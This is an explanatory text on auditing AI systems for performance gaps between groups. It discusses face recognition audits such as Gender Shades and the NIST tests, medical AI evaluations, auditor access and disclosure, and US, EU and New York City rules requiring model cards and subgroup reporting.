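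An outside funder can make an audit possible. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns staff in Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to get worse. The auditing organisation Eticas carried out the audit as part of an Inter-American Development Bank programme and published the results in 2021. The auditors interviewed developers and clinical staff, examined how the system handled personal data and compared results between groups. They found differences by age and by sex, and larger differences when they combined the two. They recommended better data protection and ways to fit the alerts into hospital work without replacing professional judgement.

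### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that finds no gap can be harder to interpret than one that does. *KAISEN* (2026) lists three possible explanations: there is no gap, the auditors examined the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small for the test to detect anything. The printed result looks the same in each case, so *KAISEN* tests auditing methods on artificial data with known gaps to find out when the methods fail and whether the auditor would notice.

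*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* shows how hard it can be to rule out the third explanation, even in a study of 45,602 women. The researchers compared screening with and without an AI as the second reader in 29 subgroups, defined by factors such as age, ethnicity and the make of X-ray machine, and saw no notable differences. But 25 of the subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. Among women scanned on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with the AI, with an interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference. That subgroup had only 35 cancers, so the gap is two women. Among women with no recorded ethnicity, the gap was 6 points, or five cancers out of 83.

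*Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* proposes a rule for subgroups with too few cases for a stable estimate, using the example of a hospital that wants to buy a model for spotting urgent problems on chest X-rays. For each such subgroup, the hospital's committee records a gap in the evidence and does not assume that the model is safe. It can then require a radiologist to check those patients' images more closely, or forbid using the model to determine how soon someone reads them.

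Once the model is in use, the hospital tracks missed cases, delays and how often doctors overrule the model, by patient group and by machine. If a patient complains of repeated errors, staff identify the version of the model and look at similar cases. A single severe event is enough to start a formal safety review. The committee can then add safeguards, ask the developer to investigate, narrow the model's use or pause it.

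## Outside auditors and legal requirements

A hospital that finds a problem with a model can protect its own patients, but it has little power to make the developer fix the model for everyone else. Pressure on developers usually comes from outsiders who publish bad results, or from laws that require developers to test their models and disclose what they find.

### Gender Shades

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three programs that classify faces by gender. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The test set held portraits of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which doctors use to describe how skin reacts to the sun. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

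| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's program misclassified 12.1% of all faces, but about one in three darker women and one in 300 lighter men. Chance can't explain that gap, since the test set had about 271 darker women and the 95% interval for IBM's error rate for them runs from roughly 29% to 41%. Differences in image quality between the parliaments' websites were a more serious worry, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison with only the South African portraits and found the same pattern.

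The portraits were also easy photos, so the results don't show how the programs would have done on snapshots or security footage.

### Companies named and companies not named

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies their results before publication. All three released new versions within seven months of the audit. In August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions on the same portraits, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. They published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

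| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Amazon's error rate for darker women in 2018 was close to those of IBM and Face++ a year earlier. This suggests that the three companies named in the audit improved because of it, and that their rivals did not learn much from it.

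The evidence has limits. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The study also covered only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. The named companies knew what kind of photo to expect in a second test, so some of their progress may not carry over to other images. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own similar test set, but the outside researchers measured 17.0%, which is a good reason not to rely on a company to evaluate its own fixes.

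Amazon objected that the researchers had used an old version of its software, and that guessing someone's gender is different from recognising a face. The second point is correct. A program that guesses gender puts a face into a category, while a face recognition program compares two photos and calculates how likely they are to show the same person, so a company could do badly at one and well at the other. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering gender classification.

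### Face recognition in US government tests

The US standards agency NIST runs its own tests of face recognition algorithms. For its 2019 report on demographic effects, it ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photos of more than 8 million people. It measured how often the algorithms matched photos of two different people (a false match) and how often they failed to match two photos of the same person (a missed match).

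In one-to-one comparisons, such as those at a passport gate, many algorithms made between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A threshold that produced one false match in 10,000 comparisons between white people could produce one in 1,000, or even one in 100, for another group. Women generally had more false matches than men. Algorithms from Chinese developers often did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is one cause of the differences. Missed matches varied much less between groups, and a few of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches when they searched a large database.

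NIST still tests algorithms as developers submit them, and publishes each one's error rates by age, sex and region of birth. The best algorithms now miss well under 1% of genuine matches when the photos are good. False match rates still differ more between groups than missed match rates do, so a buyer can't judge an algorithm from its overall accuracy. The buyer also has to consider the consequences of an error. A missed match at a passport gate means a wait for an officer, but a false match in a police search can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

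### Access, labels and freedom to publish

Buolamwini and Gebru could test the three programs because anyone could pay to use them. Outsiders can't do this with a model that runs only inside hospitals, so they need the developer's permission or a hospital's help. They also need the right kind of access. If the fracture model returns only "fracture" or "no fracture", an auditor can measure its sensitivity for small children but would need the model's scores to tell whether a lower threshold would improve it. To find out why the model fails, the auditor may also need the training data or the model itself.

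Subgroup labels are often harder to obtain than the model. NIST could use government records of people's age, sex and country of birth. Most outsiders have no comparable records, and developers may not have recorded these attributes either.

An auditor must also be free to publish. A contract can let a company delay a report or remove parts of it, and a company's terms of use may forbid publishing test results. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave staff of the evaluation organisation METR access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI agreed to embed assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies can redact some material. These organisations mostly study dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour by models, rather than how well a model works for different groups of users.

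Outsiders sometimes gain access through the courts. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. They concern a pilot programme in which AI helps decide whether Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The government agency in charge had sent compliance demands to four of the six companies involved without telling the public.

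*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) compares researchers' access to data under the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. Under the EU law, "vetted researchers" from research organisations can apply for data to study the risks that very large online platforms and search engines create for society. If officials approve the project, the platform must hand over the data or offer a workable alternative. The UK law gave researchers no such right when it passed, and only required the regulator, Ofcom, to report on their access and write guidance.

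Both laws also require platforms to assess their own risks, including those from algorithms, but largely let them choose the method. A platform could therefore meet the requirement without breaking down any results by language or group. The EU law also requires independent audits of the largest platforms. Terzis and colleagues expect traditional auditing firms to do much of this work. They fear that these firms will reduce the audits to standard checklists, pass parts of them to subcontractors and work to deadlines too tight for the more ambitious methods researchers have developed.

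### Six kinds of context

Readers can judge an auditor's independence only if the report describes how the audit was arranged. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 papers and interviewed ten experts, and identified six kinds of context that such a description should contain. Auditors can publish this context separately or add it to a model card. The researchers also scored 20 reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account.

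| Context | What the auditor should report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise, experience and possible biases | 0.75 |
| Scope | What was tested, for what use, and when the result will be out of date | 1.25 |
| Method | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Which parts of the system the auditor could use, and how much time, money and computing power they had | 0.35 |
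| Integrity | Who chose the auditor and who paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Whether independent experts checked the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |

For each of these, auditors should also give the reasons and assumptions behind their choices, and the limits on what they can conclude.

The average integrity score of 0.15 means that only three of the 20 reports, all from developers, included any information on how the testers were selected or paid. The seven reports from outside organisations, such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, included none, though three of them gave some information about access. Staufer and colleagues scored only what each report disclosed, so the audit behind such a report may still have been good. An auditor who stated that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would have received full marks for the item on review.

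The sixth item in an audit of the fracture model might name a radiologist who had rechecked the labels. The second item would include an expiry condition, such as a new version of the model or a new make of X-ray machine. Without that condition, a hospital could keep relying on an audit of a version it no longer uses.

### Model cards in US health software

Since January 2025, US law has required something close to a model card for predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, supplied by certified electronic health record software. The software's developer must give users 31 "source attributes" describing each tool. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software. Certification is voluntary, but *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary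 by the law firm Mintz, reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the attributes, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. The attributes also cover validity and fairness on test data. The rule lets developers choose how to measure fairness, so the cards may not be comparable. Developers must also manage the risks of their tools and keep the information up to date.

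These requirements are about to end. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule scheduled for publication on October 28, takes effect 60 days later. Nonalgorithmic gives the date as December 28, 2026. ONC's general reasons for the rule are that fewer requirements will reduce the burden on developers, promote innovation and give developers more time for what doctors and hospitals need. It also expects lower barriers to increase competition and choice. The rule carries out two executive orders on deregulation.

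For the source attributes in particular, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that compliance costs discouraged investment, according to Nonalgorithmic. ONC also considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion from the HTI-5 rule, the present value of saving about $108 million every year forever. This figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification requirements and revises seven, so the saving from dropping model cards alone is smaller.

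The California Department of Justice (2026) objected to the rule in February, when it was still a proposal. ONC had written that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had "accessed, recorded, or modified a single source attribute". California replied that hospitals wanted more information, not less. Its attorney general had begun asking hospitals in 2022 how they handled bias in the tools they bought. Many relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was fair, and could not see how it worked because the details were proprietary. Some had removed race from the data without checking what that did to the results.

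California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The state argued that if the cards were hard to use, ONC should improve them.

Neither side produced good evidence on how hospitals used the cards. Hospitals don't normally publish records of that use, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that nobody read them. But respondents may call transparency important without having opened a card. California's inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory, so its early findings help explain why hospitals needed the cards, but not whether the cards met that need.

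The dispute depends largely on who reads the cards. ONC had bedside clinicians in mind, few of whom have time to study a test set during a night shift. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters pointed instead to the committees that buy software and monitor its safety. Those committees read a card once before buying and again when something goes wrong, so low daily readership is not a reason to drop the cards. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. ONC reduced the number of requirements it would cut from 34 to 14, but it kept this removal.

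Hospitals can still require the 31 attributes in their contracts. A large hospital network may have the bargaining power and staff to do that, but a small rural hospital may not. The federal discrimination rule also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race or sex and to reduce the risk of discrimination. They will now have to do this without being guaranteed a description of the tool.

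### Medical devices

ONC's argument that the FDA looks after safety has two weaknesses. Many predictive tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For the AI devices it does review, the public documents rarely show whom the developers tested them on.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, published in 2024 by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues, examined the public summaries of 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries, about 25, reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 18.4% reported their age. Fewer than 1% gave any socioeconomic information.

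These percentages count summaries that described the participants. A summary could give the patients' average age without reporting results for any age group, so the share of devices with published results by race or age must be the same or lower. The FDA also sees confidential documents, some of which may contain subgroup results, but a hospital choosing between two devices can't read them.

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI devices in which it asked developers for results by subgroup and included a sample model card. Such guidance is not binding, unlike the 1998 rule that requires drug companies to present their data by sex, age and race.

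### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than US law on subgroup results. It applies strict rules to "high-risk" AI, which includes tools for hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, as well as AI in products such as many medical devices. Three parts of the Act bear on subgroup testing:

- The technical documentation, which authorities can demand, has to include the system's accuracy for the "specific persons or groups of persons" it is meant for, along with its overall accuracy.
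- The instructions for the organisations that use the system have to include its performance for such groups "when appropriate".
- Developers have to examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. If they have no other way to detect and correct such biases, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards.

The third provision helps developers label test sets by ethnicity or health, which European privacy law otherwise makes difficult. But the Act doesn't specify which groups to test, which measure to use or how many cases to include. A developer could report accuracy for men and women but leave out older women, or give a figure for small children based on ten fractures. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps.

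Outsiders will check only some of this work. For certain uses, the Act requires an approved organisation called a notified body to audit the documentation, as Terzis and colleagues explain. Developers of most hiring tools can assess themselves. Their main incentive to do this properly is the risk of a fine, which for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

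The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for most of the high-risk rules, with another year for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards were not ready. Under its timetable, the rules would apply by December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and by August 2, 2028, to products such as medical devices. The later date would apply to a fracture model.

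### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City has required outside audits that report results by subgroup since 2023. Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts job candidates and substantially influences the employer's decision. Before using such a tool, an employer must have had it independently audited within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

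impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. In this invented example, a tool selects candidates for interview:

| | Candidates | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
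| White women | 800 | 216 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 200 | 54 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 200 | 42 | 21% | 0.70 |

The ratio is 0.87 for all women and 0.84 for all Black candidates. Both are above 0.80, and US federal guidelines from 1978 treated ratios below that level as a warning sign. Only the figures for race and sex combined show that the tool selects Black women much less often. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.70 for Black women and keep using the tool. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which can exclude the smallest combined groups.

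An impact ratio doesn't measure accuracy. With enough candidates, a tool that picked at random would have ratios close to 1 but would be useless for finding good employees. A low ratio could come from a biased tool or from differences in the candidates' experience, and auditors don't have to determine which.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers without a report may still have been complying with the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that their software doesn't influence decisions enough to count. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to explain it.

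Enforcement has depended mostly on complaints, but candidates seldom know that software has ranked them. The New York State Comptroller's office reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had received two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.
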